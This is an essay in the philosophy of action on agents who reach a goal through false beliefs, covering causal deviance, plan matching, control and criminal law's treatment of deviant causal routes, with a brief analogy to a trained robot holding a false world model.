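# Reaching a goal through false beliefs: whether success also has to come in the intended way

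## Getting what one intended and getting it as intended

Philosophers of action study what makes behaviour something a person does, rather than something that happens to her, and what makes it intentional. One long-standing problem concerns people who get the result they wanted although they were wrong about how to get it. People usually reach a goal in the way they meant to if they reach it at all, so everyday talk of success and failure seldom distinguishes the two. But a person whose plan rests on a mistake can still reach her goal if something else happens to bring it about. The problem has a counterpart in machine learning, where a program can score perfectly on a task with an incorrect model of how the task works.

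In a 2003 example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes that her smoking annoys him. Joe is actually annoyed by the way she taps on her cigarette box, which she does whenever she smokes. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) retell the case in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* and judge that Susie succeeds in annoying Joe but does not annoy him intentionally. Hawley was writing about knowing how to do things. As Williams (2008) reports her view in *Propositional Knowledge and Know-How*, knowing how requires counterfactual success, which means roughly that the person would succeed at the task if she tried it in the relevant circumstances. Susie's success is not a fluke, because she will annoy Joe whenever she smokes as long as she keeps tapping the box.

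Did she fail at anything? That depends on which of four questions one is asking:

1. Did Susie reach her goal?
2. Did she carry out her plan?
3. Did events satisfy her intention?
4. Did she annoy Joe intentionally?

A goal is the state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about. Susie's goal is Joe's annoyance, and she reaches it.

It is harder to say whether Susie carried out her plan. A plan is the agent's representation of the steps by which her action is supposed to bring about the goal, and Susie's has at least two: she smokes, and the smoking annoys Joe. She does smoke, but the smoking does not annoy Joe. She carried out the plan if only the steps she had to perform count, but not if the effects she expected count too. The intended way is the causal route from action to goal that the plan represents, and Joe's annoyance did not come about by that route.

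Whether events satisfied Susie's intention depends on how much of the route she intended. She got what she intended if she meant to annoy Joe by whatever means, but not if she meant to annoy him by smoking. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, draws the same distinction for a woman who sets out to die, prepares several ways at once, and dies of something she had not planned. He answers "Yes and no" to whether she achieved her aim. But he also doubts that anyone can intend a result "by whatever means", because such an intention would include events the agent could not have foreseen, and counting those as intended would blur the line between what people do and what happens to them. This objection applies to intentions that accept literally any route, but not to those that accept a limited range of routes, as most do. Susie may not care whether Joe minds the smell of the smoke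 or the sight of it, and still feel slightly cheated when she learns about the box.

Action theorists widely accept that a person can intend to do something, succeed, and still not have done it intentionally. Pavese and colleagues' verdict on intentional action follows this point. Their example is a novice at darts who means to hit the bullseye and does so with the first throw. They explain Susie's case by her ignorance of the means, while rival explanations appeal to control or to the fit between plan and outcome.

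Whether an action is intentional also depends on how it is described. Donald Davidson, whose essays of the 1960s and 1970s set the terms of the debate, imagined someone who flips a switch, thereby turns on the light, and thereby alerts a burglar he knows nothing about. Davidson held that this is a single action, intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar". Susie's behaviour is likewise intentional under "smoking" but not under "annoying Joe".

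The four answers can vary independently. Keil describes an agent who runs into something unforeseen, adjusts the plan to include it, and still gets the result. Keil does not consider this success deviant, even though the original plan no longer applies. He also retells Roderick Chisholm's case of a reckless driver who runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle he wanted to kill. The driver's wish comes true, but the collision was not part of any plan he had.

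### What a belief does in a plan

Davidson held that we explain an action by giving the agent's reason for it, which consists of a desire for some end and a belief that the action will serve that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there. Davidson added that the reason must cause the action. Larry might also have wanted a cream soda and believed that Gus sold it, which would have given him a second reason for going. Davidson argued that the haircut is the reason Larry went because his desire for a haircut and his belief that he could get one there caused him to go.

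Later writers put an intention between the reason and the movement. Michael Bratman pointed out that desires do not determine what a person will do. Someone can want clean teeth and know that this requires a dentist, but stay at home until she intends to go. In what David Velleman called the standard story of action, the desire for the end and the belief about the means together cause an intention, which causes the body to move. Many intentions also include a plan. As Keil puts it, the agent has intentions directed at the means as well as one directed at the end.

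The belief about means therefore plays two roles. It helps to cause the action, since without it Susie would have no reason to light a cigarette when she wants to annoy Joe, and it represents a route from the action to the goal. A false belief can help to cause an action as well as a true one can. Pavese (2021) observes that the philosophical tradition has mostly used belief and desire to explain attempts. For example, a thirsty person who believes that there is water in the fridge reaches for the fridge, and gets water if the belief is true. Susie's belief completely explains her attempt, but it cannot explain her success in the same way, because it is false and she succeeds regardless.

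Cases like Susie's are successes through false belief, in which the agent reaches the goal even though the plan relied on a false belief. Susie may also be wrong about the price of cigarettes, but that mistake does not count because her plan does not depend on the price.

### Causing a result in the right way

According to a simple causal theory of action, a bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if certain mental states of the agent cause it. Davidson himself gave the best-known counterexample. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused it to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Requiring an intention instead of the desire and belief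 would not help because, as Keil notes, the climber could first form the intention to let go and then lose his nerve.

Davidson responded by requiring that the mental states cause the action "in the right way", and gave up on saying what the right way is. According to Keil, he did this deliberately. Excluding every wrong route would require stating conditions under which an intentional action of a given type always follows. That would amount to a strict law connecting mind and behaviour, and Davidson believed that there are no such laws. Others have kept looking for the missing condition. The cases that challenge their proposals are called cases of causal deviance, or waywardness, in which an intention brings about what the agent intended, but by the wrong kind of route. The route can go wrong in three places, and because the literature has several competing sets of labels for them, it is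 easier to name them by where the route goes wrong.

Sometimes the deviation occurs between the intention and the movement, as with the climber. In Harry Frankfurt's example, a man at a party plans to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery, but he is so nervous that his hands shake and the drink spills by itself. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, finds that in both stories the intention or desire makes the agent think about the act, the thought unsteadies him, and the unsteadiness produces the movement. In *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed*, Adams (1989) describes a man who intends to drop a precious vase and trembles until he drops it. He would have dropped it even if he had changed his mind. In these cases it is doubtful that the agent acts at all.

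In Davidson's other example, the deviation comes between the movement and its result. A man shoots at his intended victim and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man certainly acts, since he fires the gun intentionally, but most readers agree that he does not kill intentionally. In Adams's less extravagant variant, the bullet goes wide, glances off a brass lamp post and hits the burglar it was meant for.

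Mele (1987), in *Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains*, noticed that things can go wrong before the agent forms the intention on which he finally acts. Fred is taking a multiple-choice test. He circles the letters of the answers he is sure of on the question sheet, and later copies them to an answer sheet. For question 45 he is confident that the answer is "bee", which is next to the letter *a*, but he accidentally circles *b*, which happens to be correct. Later he sees the circle, fills in the space under *b*, and so gives the right answer, as he intends to. Everything runs normally after Fred forms that last intention, but Mele thinks it is clear that Fred did not answer correctly on purpose, any more than a student who fills in spaces at random.

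Mele used the case against Myles Brand, who had proposed that an action is intentional if it is part of the agent's plan and the agent follows that plan. When Fred fills in the answer sheet, his plan is to give the right answer by marking *b*, and he follows it exactly. One could instead credit him with a longer plan, to transfer the circle that marks his favoured answer, which he did not follow. Mele grants this but replies that we need not describe Fred that way, since he may have had only the short plan. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but much then depends on where one takes a plan to begin.

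### Where the false belief comes in

Success through false belief and causal deviance overlap, but they are not the same thing. The climber's case is deviant even though he has no false belief, because he correctly thinks that loosening his grip would free him of the weight. Adams makes the same point about the man with the vase. So no improvement in an agent's beliefs could rule out deviance between intention and movement.

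The gunman does rely on a false belief, that his bullet will hit, but his error concerns a single shot, and everything he believes about guns in general may be true. Susie has a standing false belief about what bothers Joe. Nothing freakish comes between her and the result, and the same thing happens every time. Her case can be classed as deviance between movement and result, since she makes the movements she meant to make and the surprise lies in how they affect Joe. But the fit is loose, because in the stampede case the shot causes the death, though by an absurdly indirect route, whereas Susie's smoking doesn't affect Joe's temper. Something else she does at the same time has the effect she wanted.

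Keil reports a case of Ralf Stoecker's that has features of both. A man tries to cure his nausea by injecting a substance that is in fact useless. He handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, and the nausea goes away. Like Susie, he has a false general belief, here about what the substance does, and like the gunman, he succeeds only by accident, since he would have stayed sick if he had handled the needle better.

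Fred's case is hard to classify for another reason. When he fills in the answer sheet, he correctly believes that *b* is the answer, but only because he earlier believed, falsely, that the letter he was circling stood next to "bee". His plan relied on a false belief if it covers the whole test, but on a luckily true one if it covers only the last step. Adams regards the false belief as incidental. He thinks the slip matters because it took the answer out of Fred's control, which would have spoiled the action even if all Fred's beliefs had been true.

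Some successes through false belief also involve no faulty causal link. Christoph Lumer, whose classification Keil discusses, gives the example of an agent who reaches his aim by mistaking one person for another. The intention produces the movement and the movement produces its effect in the ordinary way, and the only fault is the agent's mistake about who is who. Lumer therefore prefers the term "deviant realizations of intentions", which does not imply a faulty chain. Keil accepts the correction but keeps the old label for convenience. In Susie's case the correction affects more than the label, because a theory could describe the right kind of causal chain perfectly and still fail to cover an agent whose only fault is a false assumption.

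### Trained agents

Similar questions arise for a trained agent, a computer program that has learned through training how to choose actions in a real or simulated setting. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, that takes it from what it observes to what it does. The reward is a numerical score for its results or behaviour, and training changes the policy in ways that tend to raise the score. Its world model is whatever inside the agent represents how its surroundings work and what its actions lead to. Some designs have a separate component for this. In others, it is an open question whether the policy contains a world model, and so whether the agent has a plan in more than a loose sense. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) warns that engineers and biologists can model a system by its goal-states, and by the processes that drive it towards them, even when the system is not an agent.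 On his account, when an agent exercises control, some state of the agent moves it towards the goal at least partly because the content of that state sets out a way to get there. A world model that guides the choice of actions could plausibly be part of that content, and it can be false. Suppose a robot is rewarded for getting through a door. It has learned to press a button on the wall, and its world model represents the button as what opens the door. In fact the button does nothing, and the door is opened every time by a pressure plate in the floor where the robot has to stand to reach the button. The robot gets the same reward as one whose world model includes the plate.

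## Comparing what happened with the plan

Susie and the robot each reached the goal by a different route from the one they expected. On the simplest account of what their successes lack, an agent reaches a goal in the intended way if events follow the route in the plan.

Jerome Shaffer gave an early version in 1968, in reply to Chisholm's story of the driver who accidentally runs over the uncle he wanted to kill. As Keil reports it, Shaffer's condition is that anyone who brings about an end intentionally must also bring about the means intentionally. The driver did not hit the pedestrian intentionally, so he did not kill his uncle intentionally. Susie's case shows that the condition is too weak. If she taps the cigarette box absent-mindedly, Shaffer can say that the actual means was unintentional. But if she taps it on purpose, to pack down the tobacco, she brings about the means intentionally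 and still does not annoy Joe intentionally, because she never meant the tapping to annoy him. So the comparison has to cover what each step was for, as well as which steps occurred.

### Plans, evidence and intentions about themselves

Alvin Goldman built this comparison into a general theory in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). An action plan, in his sense, consists of a want and a set of beliefs. The agent wants some outcome and believes that a movement she can make at will would lead to it through a series of further acts, each done by doing the one before. Susie, for example, plans to move her hand to light a cigarette, smoke it, and so annoy Joe. An act is intentional if the plan causes it in the characteristic way and it comes about as the agent planned.

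The clause about the characteristic way excludes cases like the climber's. Goldman did not explain it further, because he thought a full explanation would need a great deal of neurophysiology, which it was unfair to ask of a philosopher. Keil replies that physiologists would not know which processes to look for until someone had decided, on other grounds, which movements were unintentional. He thinks they might at best find an anomaly in cases like the climber's, but would find none in Susie's, since her nerves and muscles work normally. So in Goldman's theory, the verdict on Susie depends entirely on comparing her plan with what happened.

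Alfred Mele and Paul Moser published a fuller analysis in 1994, which Di Nucci cites as an example of an account with both necessary and sufficient conditions. In outline, it has four requirements:

1. The agent performs an action.
2. A plan that contains an intention guides her in performing it.
3. The process that actually leads to the result does not diverge significantly from the one that her evidence indicated as a likely way of getting it.
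4. Her success draws on a reasonably reliable skill.

Susie meets the first two conditions, but she fails the third if her evidence pointed to the smoke. The third condition adds the agent's evidence to the matching condition, and the word "significantly" allows some mismatch. The fourth concerns skill, which comparing the planned and actual routes leaves out.

Gilbert Harman, in 1976, and John Searle, in 1983, made the matching condition part of the intention by holding that an intention represents its own causal role. Someone who intends to raise her arm intends that this very intention will make the arm go up, so if a muscle spasm raises it instead, she has not got what she intended. On this view, an agent who reaches her goal in a deviant way has still not fulfilled her intention.

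The view is harder to apply when the intention causes the result, but in an odd way, as when the climber loses his nerve after deciding to let go. Searle therefore required "continuous efficacy of intentional content", roughly meaning that what the agent intends must keep shaping events at every stage. Keil objects that nobody can meet this requirement once the movement is over, because a gunman can do nothing to keep his intention effective while the bullet is in the air.

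Susie's intention also causes the result, since it makes her smoke and she taps the box whenever she smokes. Events satisfied the intention if its content is only that this very intention should lead her to annoy Joe, but not if its content is that it should lead her to annoy him by smoking. Searle also ties acting intentionally to satisfying an intention, so on the first reading Susie seems to annoy Joe intentionally. He could reply that her intention does not guide the tapping and so fails the efficacy requirement, but then that requirement excludes her case, and the intention's reference to itself contributes little.

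Keil holds that a case is deviant only if the result fulfils the agent's prior intention, so he rejects the idea that deviance leaves the intention unsatisfied. He considers a gunman who plans to kill with a well-aimed shot to the head, notices the wild pigs, and dismisses them as unlikely to matter. If the pigs trample the victim, Keil says, this gunman has simply failed to do what he intended. Adding detail to an intention can therefore turn a deviant success into a failure.

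Applied to Susie, the accounts give these answers to the four questions:

| | Did she reach her goal? | Did she carry out her plan? | Did events satisfy her intention? | Did she annoy Joe intentionally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman | Yes | Only as far as the smoking | No separate answer, since wants and beliefs do the work of intentions | No |
| Mele and Moser | Yes | She followed it, but the process diverged | The analysis does not say | No |
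| Searle and Harman | Yes | Only as far as the smoking | No, if the intention included annoying him by smoking | No, on the same condition |
| Keil | Yes | Not in the way she foresaw | Yes, if she intended only to annoy him | No, if she would sincerely say that she did not mean it like that |

Nobody disputes that she reached her goal, and the accounts mostly agree on the last question. They differ about the intention because they include different amounts of the route to the goal in its content.

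Even a perfect match with the plan may not be enough, and it wasn't for Fred when he copied his lucky slip to the answer sheet. Mele points out that Fred also meets the conditions that Brand, Searle and Irving Thalberg had set by the mid-1980s: he acts, his intention guides the movement with no gap between them, and the action fits his idea of how he would perform it. Adams replies that Fred missed an essential sub-goal, which was to circle the letter next to "bee". But Adams concedes that Mele could add that Fred had forgotten his earlier plan by the time he filled in the answer sheet. A defender of matching would then have to compare Fred's answer with a plan he no longer has in mind.

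### Where the mistake sits in the plan

How much a false belief undermines a success depends on the belief's role in the plan. Susie's mistake is about the link from means to end, and it is serious because the step she chose only provides an occasion for the tapping. Other mistakes about the link are milder. Many of the Victorians who built London's sewers believed that cholera came from foul air and that removing the sewage would prevent the disease by removing the smell. The sewers did reduce cholera, but by keeping sewage out of the drinking water. The builders chose a step that worked, though not in the way they had in mind, and it seems natural to say that they fought cholera intentionally.

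A person can also be wrong about who or what she is acting on. Suppose a clerk has to get some papers to a Mr Lee. She hands them to a man she takes for Lee's brother and asks him to pass them on, but the man is Lee. Lee now has the papers, as she wanted, although the last step of her plan, in which the brother delivers them, never took place. Because of her mistake, her act was intentional under the description "giving the papers to the man in front of her" but not under the description "giving the papers to Lee".

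Mistakes about the chance of success usually matter less. A basketball player who thinks she almost never misses free throws, but in fact makes two in three, still scores intentionally when the ball goes in. She planned to throw the ball in a certain way and have it drop through the hoop, and that is what happened. The matching account has more trouble with someone whose real chance is tiny. A novice's dart can fly to the bullseye along exactly the path he pictured, so the routes match, yet many philosophers deny that he hit it intentionally. If they are right, intentional success requires something more than matching, such as skill.

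An agent may also reach the goal at a different time than she planned. A gardener pours boiling water into a wasps' nest, believes that the wasps are dead, and then seals the entrance with clay to tidy up. The water has only stunned them, and they suffocate behind the clay. Everything she did was part of getting rid of the nest, but when she did what killed the wasps, she believed they were already dead. Most people would probably say that she killed them intentionally. They would be less sure if she had sealed the hole a month later for an unrelated reason.

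Finally, a plan may not depend on the false belief at all. If Susie is wrong about the price of cigarettes, for example, her mistake has no bearing on how she succeeded. A rough test is to remove the false belief and see whether the agent would still have had her reason for each step. Without her belief about what annoys Joe, Susie would not. The gardener would still have boiled the water, but she would not have sealed the hole until she had boiled more.

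### How close the match has to be

If doing something in the intended way required an exact match between the plan and what happened, almost nobody would ever do anything in the intended way. Keil explains why by comparing a plan to a novel. Flaubert never says whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about whether she has one, whereas every real person either has such a mole or does not. Plans also leave details open. Someone who plans to walk to the shop has not decided which foot will land on which paving stone, but the actual walk settles those details.

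These blanks cause two problems. First, real events always contain more than the plan, so a match between them has to allow for some difference. Second, a deviant route often conflicts with no particular element of the plan. The gunman never thought about pigs, so his plan did not rule them out. He relied on a vague expectation that things would go normally. Keil therefore denies that such routes, strictly speaking, deviate from the agent's plan.

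Carl Ginet's example of a football match shows why some deviation from the plan must be allowed. A forward shoots, and the goalkeeper deflects the ball slightly, but it still goes in. Ginet thinks the forward scored intentionally, and Keil agrees. Ginet's only limit on how much deflection is allowed is that the agent must not be too lucky. Christoph Lumer proposes testing whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if she had known about the complication beforehand. The forward presumably would have, so by this test he scored intentionally. Keil adopts Lumer's test.

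Lumer's test works well for complications that threaten the plan, but less well for those that help it. If the gunman had known that his shot would miss and send the pigs over his victim, he might have fired anyway. By Lumer's test, he would then have killed intentionally, although he knew nothing about the pigs. Keil can answer that a gunman who knew about the pigs would have had them in his plan. That is true, but the test was supposed to apply to the gunman who did not know. Susie's case is a problem for the same reason. If someone had told her about the tapping, she might have given up cigarettes and just tapped the box, or she might have gone on as before, since smoking and tapping together had always worked. Whether she annoyed Joe intentionally would then depend on how much she likes to smoke, which would be strange.

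One could instead try to measure how similar the actual route is to the planned one. Bernstein, in *Deviant Causation and the Law*, distinguishes similarity in the process from similarity in the outcome and gives cases that raise problems for both. In one, Maya plans to poison Tegan at ten in the evening as storm clouds roll in. She is slow to mix the poison, arrives at a quarter to eleven, and pushes Tegan off the balcony under a clear sky. Bernstein doubts that anyone can say precisely how far this diverges from the plan. In another, an assassin shoots and misses, but the noise wakes a second assassin, sent by a different agency, who shoots the victim. The victim dies by gunshot, as the first assassin planned, and would have lived if the first assassin had not fired, but Bernstein thinks the first assassin is guilty only of an attempt. In a third case, a bullet bounces off a slab of marble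 before it kills the intended victim, and Bernstein thinks the shooter is arguably guilty of the killing.

The second and third cases together count heavily against a simple measure of similarity. Another person's decision to shoot seems to be what matters in the second, and a measure of physical resemblance would miss it. Even the third is open to dispute, since it is much like the case of the bullet that glances off a lamp post, which Adams lists as wayward. One can consistently say that the shooter is guilty of the killing and that she did not kill in the way she intended.

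### Whether "the right way" has a definition

Davidson, who refused to define the right way, would have expected all this. Keil defends the refusal with a further argument that does not depend on Davidson's view of laws. He says that there is no distinction in nature between right and wrong routes. He compares deviance to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in being unwanted. A chemist who knew everything about how the medicine acts on the body could not pick out the side effects without knowing why the patient took it.

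According to Keil, the agent can tell a deviant chain of events from a normal one only afterwards. Before he shoots, the gunman relies on the general condition that things will go normally. Once he knows what happened, he can replace that condition with a specific one and say that the course of events was unintentional because the pigs intruded. A chain is deviant if it departs from the course of events that would have fitted this later, more specific statement of the intention. Keil thinks this is a problem for causal theories of action, because they can appeal only to the attitudes that caused the movement, and the attitude that identifies the deviance comes later.

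One worry is that the agent might have changed his mind. Keil answers that the gunman's state when he made his decision already fixed what he would have said if someone with perfect foresight had asked him about the pigs. This keeps the later statement from being arbitrary, but it weakens the claim that the line can only be drawn afterwards. If the disposition existed before the shot, the agent already had some tolerance for departures from his plan, and the later statement reports it. A causal theorist could try to include that disposition among the causes of the action, although we might still have to wait for the event to find out what it was.

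In 2009, Torbjörn Tännsjö argued instead that no general criterion is needed. This has some merit as a description of how the discussion usually goes, since people can say what went wrong for the climber (he never chose to let go) and for the gunman (his shot missed) without a formula that covers both. But this helps less with a new kind of case on which people disagree, such as the Victorian sewers.

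Others still offer analyses, most of which concern what happens between intention and movement. Brand allowed no event between the two. Keil thinks this excludes too much, since ordinary actions normally have a gap between the mental cause and the movement. Mele later imagined agents whose motor systems shut down whenever anything interferes with the normal guidance of movement, so that an unnerved climber of this kind would not drop his partner. Mele left open whether human beings are built like that. Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop asked instead whether the behaviour depends on the content of the intention, so that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. The climber fails this test, because his nerves would have loosened his grip in the same way whatever the exact content of the thought that upset him.

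Susie passes all of these tests. Her intention leads in the ordinary way to her smoking, and if she had intended to soothe Joe instead, she would have kept the cigarettes in her bag. An analysis that covers only events up to the movement therefore cannot identify the deviance in her case. Keil thinks that deviance beyond the movement is harder to define in physical terms, although many others, including Davidson, thought the opposite. Susie's case supports Keil, because nothing in it is physically unusual and the deviance lies entirely in how events relate to what she believed.

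### The tolerance in criminal law

Courts must answer the question, because a defendant who intended a death and caused one by an unexpected route is guilty either of murder or of something less. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, sets out how far a result may differ from the plan in section 2.03(2). For offences that require a person to cause a result purposely or knowingly, the prosecution has not proved that element if the actual result was outside what the person intended or contemplated, unless one of two exceptions applies. The exception in paragraph (a) applies if the only difference is that another person or piece of property was harmed, or that the intended harm would have been worse. The exception in paragraph (b) applies if the actual result involves the same kind of harm as the intended one and is not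 "too remote or accidental in its occurrence" to have a bearing on the person's liability or on the gravity of the offence.

Some states have enacted the rule. *Intentional or knowing causation; different result from that intended or contemplated*, in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, follows the Code closely. The official commentary adds that a result may also depend too much on another person's voluntary conduct, which would cover the second assassin. New Jersey has a similar provision, and its courts leave the judgment to the jury. *State v. Pelham* (2003) explains that jurors may find that a victim would not have died without the defendant's conduct and still decide that the death was too remote or accidental to justify a murder conviction.

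The first exception shows how much the legal question differs from the philosophical one. If someone shoots at one person and kills a bystander instead, he has not killed the bystander intentionally in the ordinary sense, but the law treats him as if he had. The law considers the plan to judge how bad the shooter's state of mind was, and which person he killed doesn't affect that.

Even the second exception may give the planned route too much importance. Robinson (2015), in *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause*, imagines a killer with some medical knowledge who aims at the heart. The bullet hits a lung, and the victim drowns in his own blood. Everyone agrees that this is murder. But Robinson argues that the Code requires jurors to decide first whether drowning in blood is the "same kind" of harm as heart failure, as if the prosecution had to prove that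 the killer intended the manner of death. Elsewhere in the Code, the manner matters only when the definition of an offence mentions it, as an offence of causing death by poisoning would.

Robinson would keep the wording about remoteness but move it into the definition of causation. His example is a man who flees from a gunshot and is killed twenty blocks later by a falling piano. The shooter is guilty only of attempted murder, and Robinson thinks this is because the connection between the shot and the death is too weak, whatever the shooter had in mind. His proposal is simpler for juries, but it is harder to defend if the shooter knew about the piano and chased his victim to the spot just as the rope was about to give way. That is plainly murder, and the Code directly treats it as murder because the death was within the shooter's design. Robinson would have to explain how the shooter's plan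 makes the connection between the shot and the piano any stronger. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Commentary on §702-215* agrees with the Code and treats divergence from the intended result as a question about culpability.

English and German courts have both dealt with killers who were wrong about when their victim died. *Meli v The Queen* (1954), usually known as *Thabo Meli*, was a Privy Council case from Basutoland, now Lesotho. Four men plotted to kill Ntlobiseng Lekhoo. They took him to a hut and struck him over the head. Believing him dead, they rolled him over a low cliff and arranged the scene to look like an accident. The medical evidence was that the blows had not been enough to kill him, and that he had died of exposure at the foot of the cliff. The defence argued that the men were guilty of culpable homicide at most, because they intended to kill him when they struck him, but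 he died from being left at the cliff, and by then they had no intention to kill, since they thought he was already dead.

The Privy Council upheld the murder convictions. It held that the men's acts were really one transaction that could not be divided up, and that their mistake about having already achieved their purpose was "much too refined a ground of judgment" for an acquittal. The judges relied on the fact that the men had set out to do all of these acts as part of one plan, not on how closely events followed it. The men did everything in the order they meant to, so events matched the plan perfectly if only the sequence of acts counts, but departed from it at the most important point if the purpose of each act also counts, because the step meant to hide the death caused it. The judges thought that this difference should not decide a murder case, which is easier to accept as a view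 about guilt than as a view about what the men did intentionally at the cliff.

German courts reach similar results by openly making the comparison that the Privy Council avoided, between the course of events the defendant imagined and the one that occurred. The defendant must have had the main features of the causal course in mind, and only an essential deviation excludes a conviction for the completed intentional offence. A deviation is inessential if it is foreseeable from general experience of life and gives no reason to judge the act differently. In 1960, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this test to a woman who had stuffed sand into another woman's mouth, accepting that she might die. Believing the victim was dead, she threw her into a cesspit, where the victim drowned. The court treated the deviation as inessential and upheld the conviction for intentional killing. But deciding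 whether a deviation gives reason to judge the act differently still depends on a sense of what the defendant deserves.

Bernstein argues that the law still leaves deviant routes underspecified, because legal concepts do not settle how closely the actual process or outcome has to follow the plan. She describes a woman who is driving to buy a hatchet for a murder and accidentally runs over the intended victim. The woman intended the death, acted in order to bring it about, and caused it. Bernstein concludes that the law has to treat what was mere preparation as something more serious.

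This overstates the problem for criminal law. Bernstein takes the basic legal test of causation to be whether the result would have happened without the act, but as Robinson notes, lawyers generally agree that criminal liability requires a closer connection. Bernstein also considers a possible fix that the legal philosopher Douglas Husak suggested to her, which is that a defendant should escape liability when the outcome is too remote or accidental. Section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code already contained that wording. A jury given that instruction could easily find the hatchet buyer not guilty of murder.

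Her complaint that such standards are vague is harder to answer. Foreseeability, the usual test in negligence cases, depends on how specifically one describes what the defendant had to foresee. In *Mauney v. Gulf Refining Co.*, which Bernstein discusses, a woman fleeing a refinery fire tripped over a chair in her own bakery and had a miscarriage. The court held that the company could not have been expected to foresee a chair that she herself had not seen. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré objected that if courts always required such detailed foresight, hardly anyone would recover damages for later harm. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, the driver of a speeding train reversed the engine and jumped off before a collision. The crash restarted the engine, and the train hit the plaintiff in a second collision. The plaintiff won, although nobody could have foreseen that sequence of events.

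A stricter standard would also need better evidence about what defendants had planned. Courts already find it hard to establish that someone intended a death, and Bernstein doubts that they could also establish which route the person had in mind. She expects that defendants would claim they had not meant the death to happen in that way. Keil uses almost exactly this statement to separate deviant routes from normal ones, but he excludes insincere agents by stipulation, which a court cannot do.

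## Luck, control and knowledge of the means

A novice's lucky bullseye can match his plan as closely as an expert's does, so anyone who denies that the novice hit it intentionally has to say what else his success lacks. One view is that he lacks control, because he could not do it again. Another is that he lacks knowledge, because he does not know that throwing a dart like that is a way to hit the bullseye. The two views usually agree, because people who know what they are doing tend to succeed repeatedly. They disagree about Susie, who annoys Joe whenever she smokes but is wrong about why.

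### Control as a success rate

Shepherd begins by noting that when a success looks lucky, people wonder whether the person could do it again. In his example, Frankie is a hopeless baseball player who has never hit a home run. He closes his eyes and swings, intending to hit one, and the ball lands just beyond the fence. Frankie's intention caused exactly what he intended. But if the pitch had been an inch higher, or his arms slightly more tired, he would almost certainly have missed, so he had very little control over the home run.

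To measure control, Shepherd needs a plan, a standard of success and a set of circumstances. He takes his idea of a plan from Myles Brand, who modelled it as a set of acts, an order in which the acts depend on one another, and a list of the results that are goals. The goals need their own entry because two people can follow the same cake recipe with different plans, one to have a cake and the other to test the recipe. The standard of success sets how closely behaviour has to fit the plan, or some part of it such as the goal. The circumstances are situations in which the agent acts on the same plan while other things vary. Her degree of control is then her success rate:

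degree of control = (circumstances in which she meets the standard) ÷ (all circumstances in the set)

The plan must also help to cause what she does in each of these circumstances. Suppose Bill throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 circumstances and hits it 11 times, so his control over hitting the bullseye is 0.11. If the dart lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, his control by those easier standards is 0.46 and 0.82.

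The success rate means little unless the circumstances are well chosen. Shepherd wants the set of circumstances to be large enough that adding more hardly changes the rate, and he wants whoever chooses it to state what stays fixed and what varies. Beyond that, the choice depends on what one wants to find out. An amateur darts player may play well in his own pub with his own darts and badly anywhere else, and both facts are worth knowing. Shepherd denies that either rate is the amateur's real degree of control, or that averaging them would give it, because an average would hide the reasons for the difference. He compares an agent's control to a histogram with many dimensions.

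### Luck on a single occasion

A success rate describes what an agent can generally do, but a capable agent can still be lucky on a particular occasion. The gunman who misses and stampedes the wild pigs may be an excellent shot. Shepherd therefore needs a further definition that applies to single events, and he builds it around the circumstance the agent is actually in. Someone who is anxious but well rested might do badly across situations that share only his anxiety and well across situations that share only his rest. To judge what he did on one particular afternoon, we have to fix both, along with anything else that affects his performance, and then ask how things might have varied from there. Shepherd calls the result a comprehensive set of circumstances. Relative to that set, a plan causes behaviour non-deviantly if three conditions hold:

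1. The behaviour fits the plan about as closely as this agent's behaviour normally does across the set.
2. It comes about by a causal pathway that, whenever the agent takes it, leads often enough to that degree of fit.
3. The plan is one of its causes.

Killing the victim is a normal result for a good marksman, and the gunman's plan did cause him to fire. His success is deviant because of the pathway, as missing someone and frightening the local pigs rarely kills that person. Frankie's home run, by contrast, is deviant because hitting one is far outside his normal range.

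Climbers who lose their nerve are a harder test for Shepherd's definition. He imagines a climber whose grip is so loose that breathing heavily would release the rope, and then a purer case, in which an angel balances on the head of a pin. The angel intends simply to fall. Its intentions produce completely random movements, but any movement will make it fall. By Shepherd's definition the fall is not deviant, and he accepts this because some plans are easy to carry out. His reply is consistent, but it shows that under his definition, letting go from nerves is deviant only when nerves are unreliable. If a climber's nerves loosened his grip every time he intended to let go, and his plan didn't specify a method, he too would let go non-deviantly. That is hard to accept, because the original climber's trouble seemed to be that he never chose to open his hand, which would still be true if his nerves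 were more reliable.

Shepherd also discusses an agent who succeeds only 4 per cent of the time, by exactly the same pathway as when she fails. He counts her successes as non-deviant although luck plays a part in them. This fits badly with his requirement that a non-deviant success be within the agent's normal range, unless that range includes every result the pathway produces in its ordinary operation, even rare ones.

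He then uses these definitions to say what intentional action is. In outline, an agent does something intentionally if and only if:

1. her plan causes her behaviour;
2. the behaviour fits a relevant part of the plan closely enough;
3. it fits because she exercised control;
4. it is close enough to a typical case of the kind of action in question;
5. the plan is a good one, meaning that following it is a reliable way to do that kind of thing.

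Nothing in this list requires the plan to be true. Shepherd's example is Harriet, a high jumper whose eyesight makes the bar look higher than it is. She therefore plans a more forceful jump than she needs, and clears the bar more often than she would with accurate sight. Her plan is good partly because her belief about the bar's height is false.

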